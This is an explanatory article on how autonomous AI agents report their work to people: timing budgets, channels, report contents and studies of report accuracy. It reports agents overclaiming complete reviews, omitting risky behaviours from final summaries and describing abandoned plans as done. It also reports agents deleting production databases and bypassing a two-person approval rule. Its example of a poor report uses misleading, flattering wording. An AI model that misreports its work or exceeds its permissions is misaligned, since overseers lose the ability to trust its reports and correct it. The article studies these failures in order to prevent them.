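# How autonomous AI agents report to people: what to say, when, and through which channel

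## What an agent's report is and when it comes in time

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as run code, edit files or send messages. An agent's report is any message to a person about that work, whether it comes from the agent or from the software around it. It can be a few lines at the end of a coding session, an email, a comment in a shared task list or an alarm on an engineer's phone at night. Agents now work unwatched for minutes, hours or days, so most people know what an agent did only from its reports.

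*ADEPTS*, a design framework from Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), says an agent should track its progress and show its status so that the user can understand the situation or resume control. To resume control, the user needs the report while there is still time to act. An accurate report that a database has been lost comes too late for the user to prevent the loss.

### How agents work and what records they leave

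Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as a model that directs its own work in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. For example, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent takes the actions itself, and the person may see little between the instruction and the outcome.

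People have stopped following each step partly because agents do and write so much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, along with some 2,400 words of output. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Expert users, who were best able to judge the steps, also had the most to read, with 3,200 words per instruction against roughly 600 for novices.

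Duration also matters, though not for every task. Anthropic reports that half of Claude Code's turns end within about 45 seconds, but some last much longer. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. Nobody sits and watches an agent for that long. Some agents also hand parts of a task to subagents working in parallel, so there is no single sequence of actions to follow.

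A run of this kind can leave two records. One is the execution log, in which the surrounding software records tool calls and their results. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists the agent's exchanges with the model, its tool use and its messages to other agents among the things such software should capture. The other record is the agent's own account, which is text the model generates about the work. If an agent deletes a file, a properly configured log contains the deletion even if the agent doesn't mention it.

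*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the agent's own account from the record of what it did. The agent writes its own files about an investigation, while three separate programs capture its tool traffic, shell commands and file changes. Another process then compares the two sets. The boundary is less clear in many products, because logs often also store the model's written reasoning. That reasoning belongs with the agent's own account because the model produced it, even though software saved it.

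An agent's log is better evidence than its summary but takes longer to read. Runs vary from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Most people therefore start with the summary, even though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the summaries they measured referred to only about one action in eleven.

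### Kinds of report and their recipients

Reports differ in when they come and what they require of the reader. The examples in the table are invented and concern an agent that moves a company's customer database to a new server.

| Kind of report | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final summary | The agent's closing account of what it did and what resulted | "I moved all 214 tables. The new database is 8% smaller than the old one, and I have not found out why." |
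| Progress update | A message during the work that asks for nothing | "140 of 214 tables copied, about two hours left." |
| Decision request | A message that asks a person to choose, approve or supply something before the agent goes on | "The new database is 8% smaller. Should I still delete the old copies?" |
| Alert | A message meant to draw attention at once because something may be wrong | "Deletion of the old copies is running and the new ones look incomplete." |
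| Digest | Several items held back and sent together at a set time | "Overnight: four jobs finished, one needs review." |

Organisations use the word "alert" differently. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in Google's guide to running large services, counts tickets and email notices as alerts, along with pages, which interrupt whoever is on duty by pager or phone. Under the table's narrower definition, a ticket that waits in a queue until Monday is not an alert.

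The obvious recipient of a report is the person who set the task, who can correct the instruction or cancel the work. Colleagues may depend on the same files or be on duty when something breaks. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, can withdraw its access. The developer, who built the model or the product, can fix a fault that recurs across many customers. Authorities, such as a regulator or the police, may have powers that the others lack.

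Outsiders affected by an agent's actions are the easiest people to forget. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly documented incidents with AI systems. In one, an agent testing what it could do with a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then could not restore their place. That member had no connection to the agent or its user, so the agent had no screen on which to show them a report.

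### The time budget

A report comes in time if its recipient can still change the outcome. That condition can be written as a sum:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{deliver}} + T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{act}} \le W$$

*W*, the intervention window, is the time from the first sign of a problem until nobody can prevent or undo the harm. The window opens at the first sign even if no one has seen it, so detection takes up part of the available time. *MobileGrail* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents that operate phones, defines a similar window in steps instead of minutes. It opens at the step where the evidence so far shows that an action serves a violation, and closes at the action that commits the violation. One run may contain several harmful events, each with its own window. *W* is wider in one respect, because it stays open while the harm can still be undone,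 for example from a usable backup.

Chemical engineers already design alarms around such a calculation. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate the available time by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate of change. For a compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C, that is 40 degrees divided by the speed of heating. In that time an operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act, and the industry guideline they follow recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes. All three faults they simulated in a xylene plant left far less time, so they concluded that even reliable alarms for those faults could not count as a layer of protection.

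Detection time runs from the first sign of a problem until a person or program recognises it. It grows when nothing checks the thing that failed, or when the check comes only at the end of the job. An agent that misreads its own results will also carry on and build on the mistake. Wang and colleagues found 152 incidents in which an error went unnoticed before it affected later actions or people. In one, a coding agent wrote an access check with its logic reversed, and more than 170 applications shipped with the flaw.

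Delivery takes seconds if the system sends a message at once. It takes hours if the warning is held for the agent's summary at the end of the job or for a digest due at nine, and if the address is wrong, the warning never reaches the person who needs it.

How quickly a person notices a report depends on their circumstances, such as whether they are asleep, in a meeting or facing a full inbox. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services where time is critical and 30 minutes for others. Google bases these times on how much harm it will tolerate. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter, so its engineers have to react within minutes. Google's systems can send a page by email, text message, automated call and app, and some teams have a second person on duty for pages that the first one misses. An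 acknowledgement records that a named person has received the alert and taken charge, which shows when the time to notice has ended. Frequent pages lengthen that time, because people begin to skim or ignore them.

People take longer to understand what an agent did when they have to reconstruct it from a log. *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who work with agents, found that a chronological log suits step-by-step review but makes it laborious to compare distant entries or recover a direction the agent abandoned. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that people can intervene before they have a complete explanation. Someone who can safely halt a job may do so on suspicion and investigate afterwards.

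Time to act covers the decision, any approval it needs and the action itself. In the response to computer attacks, human decisions and approvals typically take up most of this time, according to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026). The means of acting can also fail. Wang and colleagues describe a Meta employee who watched an agent delete her email and sent repeated stop commands from her phone without effect. She had detected and understood the problem, but by the time she reached her computer and ended the process, more than 200 messages were beyond recovery. Guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, treats an alarm as one part of a chain that must also include the sensor, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to act.

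Faster detection cannot make up for a slow response. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) models the problem as a race in which harm and detection each arrive at random, at constant rates α and γ, and the remedy takes a further *m* seconds. The probability of preventing the harm is then

$$P = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}\,e^{-\alpha m}$$

If harm arrives after an average of 50 seconds and detection takes an average of 10, an instant remedy prevents the harm in 83% of cases, and a remedy that takes 30 seconds prevents it in 46%. Perfect, immediate detection would raise the figure for the 30-second remedy only to 55%. The model assumes the remedy always works once in place, so real results would be worse.

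Some actions happen too fast for a message to reach a person in time. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. They classed 60 of their 695 incidents as failures that were visible but left no meaningful chance to step in, and in 54 of those the agent was working largely on its own. The incidents come from public incident databases, so these counts cannot show how common such failures are.

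### A worked example

In an invented case, an agent moves a customer database to a new server overnight. The transfer cuts off long text entries, so many customers' records are incomplete in the new database. At 02:00 the log records that the new database is smaller than the old one, just as the agent starts deleting the old copies. The last of them will be gone by 02:40, so the window is 40 minutes. A monitoring program that runs every five minutes detects the mismatch at 02:05 and sends a message that arrives at 02:06.

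| | Email | Page |
|---|---|---|
| First sign in the log | 02:00 | 02:00 |
| Program detects the fault | 02:05 | 02:05 |
| Message arrives | 02:06 | 02:06 |
| Person notices it | 08:30 | 02:12 |
| Person understands the problem | after 08:30 | 02:18 |
| Person stops the deletion | too late | 02:22 |

The page takes 5 + 1 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 22 of the 40 minutes. The email, even with the same wording, takes 390 minutes before its reader starts thinking about the problem.

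The page lets the engineer save only some of the data. If the deletion runs at a steady pace, 55% of the old copies are gone by 02:22 and 45% remain. Each table has its own window, so even this quick response came too late for a table that the agent deleted at 02:10. Each minute cut from the total delay would save another 2.5% of the data. If the on-call rule allowed 30 minutes to respond, the engineer could start as late as 02:36, take ten minutes to understand the problem and act, and finish at 02:46, when nothing would be left to save.

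### Pausing before an irreversible step

Suppose instead that the agent stops at 02:00, before deleting anything, and sends a decision request that gives the sizes of both databases. The old copies stay in place until someone answers. The left side of the sum is as long as before, but the window now closes when a person approves the deletion instead of at 02:40, so an email read at 08:30 is early enough. The agent asks before every such deletion, whether or not anything has flagged a fault, so the pause does not depend on the monitoring program. The person who answers still has to notice that the sizes differ.

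Waiting in this case means a delay of six and a half hours and the cost of keeping two databases for that time. In other cases the delay itself does harm, for example when the agent is repairing a service that customers cannot use. Prakash points out that conditions may also change during a long wait, so an approval can be based on facts that are no longer true.

Pausing to ask a person helps only if the agent actually stops and someone reads the question. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Anthropic has found that users of its products sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests when a task involves dozens of actions, which is a reason to pause only before the few irreversible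 steps.

An agent can make some of those steps reversible. If the agent in the example took the old copies out of use at 02:00 but scheduled their deletion for a week later, it would not need to ask anyone that night, and the engineer who opened the email at 08:30 would have more than six days to act on it.

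## What the message should say

A report should contain the facts its reader may need to decide whether to accept the work, check it, correct it, stop it or answer a question. If it contains those facts, it can leave out most of what the agent did. For example, an engineer who opens the agent's email at 08:30 can protect the old database only if the agent mentioned that the new one is smaller.

### Published frameworks

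Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, set out twelve difficulties in communication between people and agents. Five concern what an agent has to convey to its user, and each takes the form of a question:

- **A1: "What can the agent do?"** ChatGPT, asked to chart a public dataset about leaves, charted simulated data instead. It could sometimes browse the web, but the tool that ran its code had no internet access.
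- **A2: "What is the agent about to do?"** An agent that clears disk space deletes project documents the user had meant to review first.
- **A3: "What is the agent currently doing?"** A shopping agent finds, halfway through its purchases, that the cheapest shop will not ship until next month.
- **A4: "Were there any side effects or changes to the environment?"** An agent booking a flight also signs the user up for a credit card, because the card brings a better deal.
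- **A5: "Was the goal achieved?"** An agent delivers a 100-page literature survey, and the user cannot easily tell whether it missed important papers.

The chart example is real, and the other four are hypothetical. Bansal and colleagues drew the questions from earlier research and their own experience building agents, but did not test whether answering them helps users. A final summary mainly has to answer A4 and A5, and a request for approval has to answer A2. A1 matters whenever a limitation has affected the result, as it did with the chart.

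A reader can have all the facts and still not see what they mean. Human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to written handovers. In its example, the reader needs to know that a door is locked, that it blocks the current goal, and that they will soon need a particular key. In the database case, the engineer needs to know that the new copy is 8% smaller, that customer data may therefore be missing, and that deleting the old copy would make the loss permanent.

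In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used Endsley's levels to build a model of agent transparency for people who supervise robots and other autonomous systems. At level 1, the agent shows its goals, current state and plans. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the outcome it expects and how uncertain that outcome is. The agent's reasoning is the main addition to Endsley's scheme, and it helps with troubleshooting. An engineer who knows that the agent stopped because of a size mismatch rather than a network fault knows where to start looking.

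*A2H* ("agent-to-human"; Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a message format for agents that contact people. Each request for help contains the reason for it, the context (what has happened) and the required input (what the person needs to do). The format has four types of message, which differ in the reply they call for.

| A2H type | Purpose | Expected reply | What the agent does meanwhile |
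|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Authorise a risky action, such as deleting files | Allow or deny | Stops at once |
| Clarification | Choose between several valid courses | One of the options | Pauses that line of work |
| Solicitation | Supply missing information, such as a file | The information | Waits for it |
| Notification | Report progress or completion | None, or an acknowledgement | Carries on |

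Every message also has a one-line summary, a fuller body and a list of possible actions, which a chat program can show as buttons. In a simulated case, an agent repairing a checkout service could not tell which of two configuration files was active, so it sent an engineer a short summary with a button for each file. Liang and colleagues used the case to demonstrate the format and did not test whether it helps people make better decisions. The format has no field for a deadline or for what the agent will do if nobody replies, and people need to know both to decide how soon to answer.

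### The contents, item by item

Nine items cover the content these frameworks specify and the content they omit. A progress update may need only one or two, while a final summary or a decision request may need most of them.

| Item | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Result compared with the request | Accept the work or send it back |
| What changed, and where | Where to look, and whom to tell |
| What the agent did not do or check | Finish or test the work before relying on it |
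| Departures from the instructions or plan | Approve the departure or reverse it |
| Evidence for each main claim | Rely on the claim or check it first |
| Uncertainty | Go ahead, wait or investigate |
| Side effects and costs | Repair the damage or set a limit |
| What nobody can undo, and the last moment to stop it | Step in now or leave it until later |
| Decision needed, options, and what happens without an answer | Choose, pass the question on or let the default stand |

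In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of the 339 claims they classified, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. This figure covers only errors that users caught, so it may not hold for errors that nobody noticed.

**The message should compare the result with the request.** Without that comparison, people close unfinished tasks, because "Done" is useful only if the reader knows what the agent was trying to do. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the work to a repository and reported "Done". The user had asked it to update an existing pull request (a proposed change awaiting review), but that pull request was linked to a different copy of the repository, so it had not changed. If the agent had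 named both the pull request and the place it pushed to, the user could have spotted the mismatch without investigating.

**A report should name the exact version, file, account or machine that the agent changed.** After pushing a fix, one agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version, and the new one had not started. A user who believed the report would have stopped watching for the fault. Readers also need the exact details to warn colleagues who use the same things.

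**What the agent did not do or check.** An agent tested a plugin by starting it with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally", but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. If the agent had said that it hadn't tried the plugin in the real program, the user would have known what to test first. For partly finished work, *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)* recommends showing the outcome of each part. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but found no rental car, the user can then see that only the car is left to deal with. A single status for the whole trip, such as "Request failed" or "Trip booked", would hide either the bookings that worked or the missing car.

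An agent should report any departure from its instructions or plan. It can pursue the right goal by a method its user would not have chosen. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that fails to get data from a website and starts to file a freedom of information request instead. The user may welcome this or may have good reasons not to contact the authority, and can stop the request only if they hear about it before it goes out. If the report omits a departure, readers will assume that the agent followed the plan, and may then build on work that doesn't exist or look for a fault in the wrong place. Doing less than the instructions required is also a departure, even when the agent had a good reason to hold back.

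**The message should include evidence for each main claim**, such as a test result, a link or a file, and the evidence has to support that claim. One agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code, and kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It reported "All clean". The line showed that a check had run but did not rule out errors, and a later check found a formatting error. If the agent had quoted the line, a reader who knew Biome could have seen that it didn't support the claim. Evidence becomes more important as information goes through more steps before reaching the user. Wang and colleagues point out that agents increasingly retrieve, rewrite and pass on material before it reaches a user, who then struggles to tell where it came from and whether anyone verified it.

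**Uncertainty.** An agent may make a guess at one stage of its work and report it as fact at the next. Yang and colleagues describe an agent investigating why an audio program played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio, but the final report called that component the established cause. Nobody had tested it separately, so a developer could have wasted time replacing a part that worked. Naming the suspected component and the test that would settle the question would have been more useful. A vague "should" is less helpful, as the plugin's user found.

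**Side effects and resources used.** An agent should report side effects because it can do exactly what its user asked and still cause trouble elsewhere. In examples from Bansal and colleagues, one agent archives old files and slows down every other program on the computer, and another collects research documents and downloads malware along with them. A report limited to the task would mention neither problem, so the user would not know there was anything to repair. The agent should also report how much money, computing time and other people's work the task took. A user who learns that a job cost $400 can set a limit before the next one.

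**The message should state what can't be undone and the last moment to stop it.** The reader needs this to decide how soon to act. "I will delete the old copies at 14:00; press Stop before then to keep them" is more useful than "Cleanup will follow", which gives no time and no hint that the cleanup is permanent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents summarise significant changes afterwards, especially irreversible ones, but recognise that users need to hear about some of them beforehand.

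**When an agent needs a decision, its message should ask a clear question, list the options, and say what the agent will do if it gets no answer.** If the message only describes a problem, the reader may take it for a progress update and move on. Each option should include its consequences so that the reader doesn't have to reconstruct them from the log. Without a stated default, someone who was away for a week can't tell whether their silence stopped the work or allowed it to continue. A sensible default usually keeps the most choices open, which does not always mean waiting.

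### Evidence from hospital handovers

Hospitals have tested whether standardizing the contents of patient handovers reduces mistakes. When a shift ends, a doctor hands patients over to a colleague, who may know little about them beyond what the handover includes. I-PASS, a format for handovers, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

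*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) describes the introduction of a handoff program among junior doctors on children's wards in nine hospitals. Researchers compared six months before the change with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from medical care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
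| Harm from medical care that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the hospitals may explain part of the fall in errors. The hospitals also introduced I-PASS with workshops, observation, feedback and a publicity campaign, so it is unclear how much the format contributed on its own. Handovers became more complete across the nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly in only six.

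Later research gives the result qualified support. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), covers ten studies of I-PASS, two of them randomised trials. It rates the evidence that I-PASS improves patient outcomes as moderate certainty, and the evidence for SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a rival format, as low certainty. Almost all the studies in the review took place in teaching hospitals.

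Some of the benefit should carry over to AI agents. According to AHRQ's *Tool*, a guidance page on I-PASS, standard scripts can be easier to write and take in, and organisations that use them are more likely to avoid omissions. These advantages do not depend on medicine. Software can also enforce a template more strictly than a hospital can, by blocking any report that leaves the "not checked" line empty.

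Other parts of I-PASS are harder to transfer to agents' reports. The incoming doctor can ask questions and repeats the plan back, so either doctor can catch a misunderstanding. An agent that emails a report gets no sign that the reader has understood it. A template is also better at preventing omissions than false statements. The agent that reported "All clean" could also fill in "Not checked: nothing". The hospital results are a good reason to give agents' reports a fixed structure, but we can't infer from them how many errors it would prevent.

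### Fullness and brevity

A message that covers all nine items in full can be long. The length can be justified because an agent cannot predict which details its reader will need, and readers won't ask about a problem they don't know about. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that someone working only from an agent's summary could recover about a fifth of the action log. But summaries covered at least as much of the log in sessions that later needed human correction as in other sessions. This suggests that simply listing more actions would not have warned users of trouble, and that which actions the agent mentions matters more than how many.

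Messages should be brief because readers miss important facts among unimportant ones. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs someone's social media accounts and sends dozens of updates a day about drafts, schedules and statistics. One update, sent before a post goes out, mentions that the agent has moved it to a different time. The user overlooks the update, and the post appears during a sensitive industry event and causes a backlash.

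Bishop and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off. Thirteen students spent ten minutes on a computer game in which they fetched supplies and messages for five patients in different rooms, and then had five minutes to write a handover for a successor. Software combined each student's account with the game's log to produce new handovers. One version listed everything known, and another gave priority to the outstanding tasks and where to carry them out. The researchers valued each correct fact by the amount of searching it would save the successor. If a patient could be in any of five rooms, for example, a report that narrowed the choice to two would earn 60% of the credit for naming the right one. They then divided the total by the report's length in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process:

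$$\text{value density} = \frac{\text{search cost saved}}{\text{length in tokens}}$$

The version that gave priority to outstanding tasks saved more searching per token than the full list. Bishop and colleagues recognise that this measure can favour reports too short to be useful, so they also looked at the total saved. The savings are estimates because no successor took over a game. Their summary score also assumes that a false statement does about three times as much harm as a missing one, because the successor first goes to the wrong place and then has to search anyway. The exact ratio is specific to the game, but the harm from false statements is another reason to keep reports short, since every extra claim could be wrong.

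The usual compromise is to put the conclusion and exceptions first and provide details on request. A2H allows this by separating the summary from the body, and Bansal and colleagues suggest an overview from which users can explore the agent's activity. Yocco recommends a lasting history for people who were away while the agent worked, and a button that opens the agent's log with sensitive material removed.

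However, Yocco accepts that many people will never open the log. In his research, insurance professionals judged a system by its final result. Someone who expects a premium between $500 and $600 accepts a quote of $550 at once and looks for an explanation only if the quote is, say, $900. So if the system wrongly quoted $550 when the correct premium was $900, nobody would look at the details that could reveal the mistake.

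Whoever orders the items in a report decides what most readers see. An agent that writes its own summary makes this choice itself, and it may put a serious fault among the details because it judged the fault minor, or omit it because it didn't recognise it as a fault. The organisation that runs the agent can take over part of the choice by fixing the order in a template. It can also have the surrounding software copy certain events, such as failed tests, deletions and payments, from the execution log to the top of every report. Such rules catch only what someone thought of in advance. The need for a rule about deletions is easy to foresee, but few people would think to write one about a new database that is 8% smaller than the old one.

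### The database message, badly and well

In the database example, suppose the agent has stopped before deleting the old copies. It has counted the records in every table but has not compared their contents, so it does not know that the transfer cut off long text entries. It is due to switch staff to the new database at 09:00. A poor message might read:

> **Subject: Migration update**
>
> Great news! The customer database migration is complete. I transferred and verified all 214 tables, and the new database is 8% smaller, which will reduce storage costs. The new server is performing well and everything is ready for the morning. The only remaining step is routine cleanup of legacy files. Would you like me to go ahead?

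A better one, in under 120 words, would be:

> **Subject: Delete the old customer database? Decision needed before 09:00**
>
> I have copied all 214 tables, but the new database is 8% smaller and I don't know why. Customer data may be missing.
>
> You told me to delete the old database tonight. I have not done so, because nobody could restore it afterwards.
>
> Every table has the same number of records in both databases (counts.csv), but I have not checked whether the records are complete.
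>
> Your options are:
> 1. Keep the old database while I compare the records, which will take about two hours (recommended).
> 2. Delete it now.
>
> If nobody answers by 09:00, I will keep both databases, at $20 a day, and staff will stay on the old one.

The new subject line contains the question and the deadline, so the engineer can see that the message is urgent even in a full inbox, whereas "Migration update" looks like something to read later.

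The better message replaces "complete" with "copied all 214 tables", which is the part of the job the agent can vouch for. Both messages mention the 8% difference, but in the poor one the agent calls it a saving without evidence, which makes the only warning sign look like good news. In the better one, the agent says it has no explanation for the difference and adds what that could mean for customers.

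"Verified" alone doesn't show what the agent checked. A better message describes the check, names the file that holds the results and states what the check could not detect. For example, comparing record counts can miss serious damage, because a record whose text was cut short in the transfer still counts as one record. An engineer who reads both the result and this limitation can see that the next step is to look inside the records.

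The phrase "routine cleanup of legacy files" hides the most dangerous step in the job. An engineer in a hurry could approve it without realising that the files are the only complete copy of the customer data. The better message calls the step deletion and says it can't be undone. It also says that the agent has departed from its instructions and why, because the engineer might otherwise assume that the old database was already gone.

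"Let me know" leaves the engineer to work out what the choices are. The engineer can answer the numbered options with a single digit, and the two-hour estimate shows how much time caution would take. The recommendation saves time but may also sway a reader who hasn't thought it through, which is one reason to put the facts first. The last line gives a safe default in case the engineer doesn't reply, along with the downside of not replying.

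The better message omits the praise, the remark about the server's performance and the offer to answer questions, because none of them affects the decision. It also omits the order in which the agent copied the tables and the commands it used, which the engineer can find in the log. The agent could include the warning about the 8% only because it had compared the sizes of the two databases. If it hadn't, the engineer would still have learned from the "Not checked" line that nobody had confirmed the records were complete.

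## How far agents' own reports match what they did

A well-structured report can still leave out something the reader needs to know or state something false. A reader who suspects an omission can ask for more detail, but a confident false statement gives them no reason to ask. Researchers have measured both faults, mainly in coding agents because their detailed logs can be compared with their reports. Three of the studies use SWE-chat, a public collection of almost 6,000 coding sessions that developers agreed to share, so their results are not fully independent.

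### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim in an agent's final summary to at most one action in the execution log. Their omission measure is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions that a claim refers to}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

They could calculate it for 5,115 of their 5,851 sessions. The average was 0.906, hence the figure of about one action in eleven.

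That figure sounds worse than it is, because each claim can match only one action. "I read all 40 configuration files" would count as mentioning one action and omitting 39. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary had four claims, which can cover at most 7% of the actions.

A good summary also leaves out most actions. Someone deciding whether to accept a bug fix rarely needs a list of the files the agent opened while looking for the bug. The measure gives every action the same weight, so a summary that mentioned 58 of 59 actions but left out that the agent deleted a database would score far better than one that mentioned only the deletion.

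The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the summary alone. Software sorted the logged actions into six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands. A language model then read only the summary and listed the types of action it implied. The F1 score combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed. A perfect match scores 1, and the average was 0.20. A short summary of a long log also scores low on this measure, even when it is accurate. A list of four correct actions scores only 0.13 against a log of 59. A developer who knows the project might also infer more from a summary than the model did.

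After the researchers controlled for session and summary length, the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) looked at omissions that a user would care about. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching a web page, and simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file or a page that no longer existed. Nobody attacked or misled the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent responded with at least one behaviour that the researchers rated as medium or high severity, such as searching through files unrelated to the task or emailing strangers for help.

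The agents disclosed only 51% of these behaviours in their final reports. The figure counts behaviours rather than runs, and an affected run had two on average. It also includes plans the agents never carried out, which a user may not need to hear about. But agents still left out 41% of the behaviours they carried out successfully.

The software around the model made a large difference to how much agents disclosed. GPT-5 agents disclosed 86% of the behaviours in OpenAI's Codex and about 54% in two other systems. However, the Codex runs accounted for 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims that the researchers found in the GPT-5 runs, so a system that discloses more is not necessarily more accurate. Larger and newer models did not consistently disclose more than smaller and older ones.

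A language model classified the behaviours, and its labels matched those of experts on 96.5% of a sample of 260. The 65% figure describes runs in which something had already gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often agents cause trouble in ordinary work. The 41% figure is more worrying for anyone who relies on summaries, because users most need a full account when the agent has to improvise.

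### Reports and abandoned plans

Agents often state a plan before they start and then depart from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Dropping a step is often sensible, for example when a file turns out not to need changing, and sessions where agents departed further from the plan were no more likely to need correction afterwards. But a summary misleads the reader if it describes the original plan instead of what the agent did.

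To test this, the researchers turned the plan (*P*), the log (*L*) and the report (*R*) into sequences of action types. They then compared how well the report fitted each of the other two:

$$\text{repair index} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences, even if other steps come in between. |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

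Suppose an agent plans to read some code, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one, but never runs the tests. Its summary, "I updated the handler and ran the tests", lists two steps. Both are in the plan, so the first term is 2/2. Only the edit is in the log, so the second term is 1/2, and the index is 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally fit the plan better than the log. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports usually fitted the log better when agents followed their plans, and the plan better when agents departed furthest from them.

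Part of this pattern follows from the formula. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences and the result barely changed, but that adjustment does not remove this limit. The index is also coarse, because most reports contain only a few claims. It compares types of action, so a report can resemble the plan and still describe the outcome correctly.

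The finding can still help readers decide what to check. If they know that an agent changed course, they can start with its claims about the steps of the old plan.

### Claims to have finished the work

An overclaim is an agent's statement that it did work that its own record shows it did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to test for overclaims. They asked agents to review a set of files in each of five scenarios: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Every set was small enough for each model to process at once. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

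The researchers then checked the log to see which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. For each of these 774 runs, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of missed files. It found that the agent admitted the gap in 19.6% of the runs, did not mention it in 27.5%, and claimed a full review in 52.8%. The researchers call the last two groups, 80.4% in total, misleading.

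| Model | Runs that reached every file | Incomplete: admitted the gap | Incomplete: did not mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
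| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs. Each model had 100 runs except Gemini, which refused the three code reviews and so had 40.

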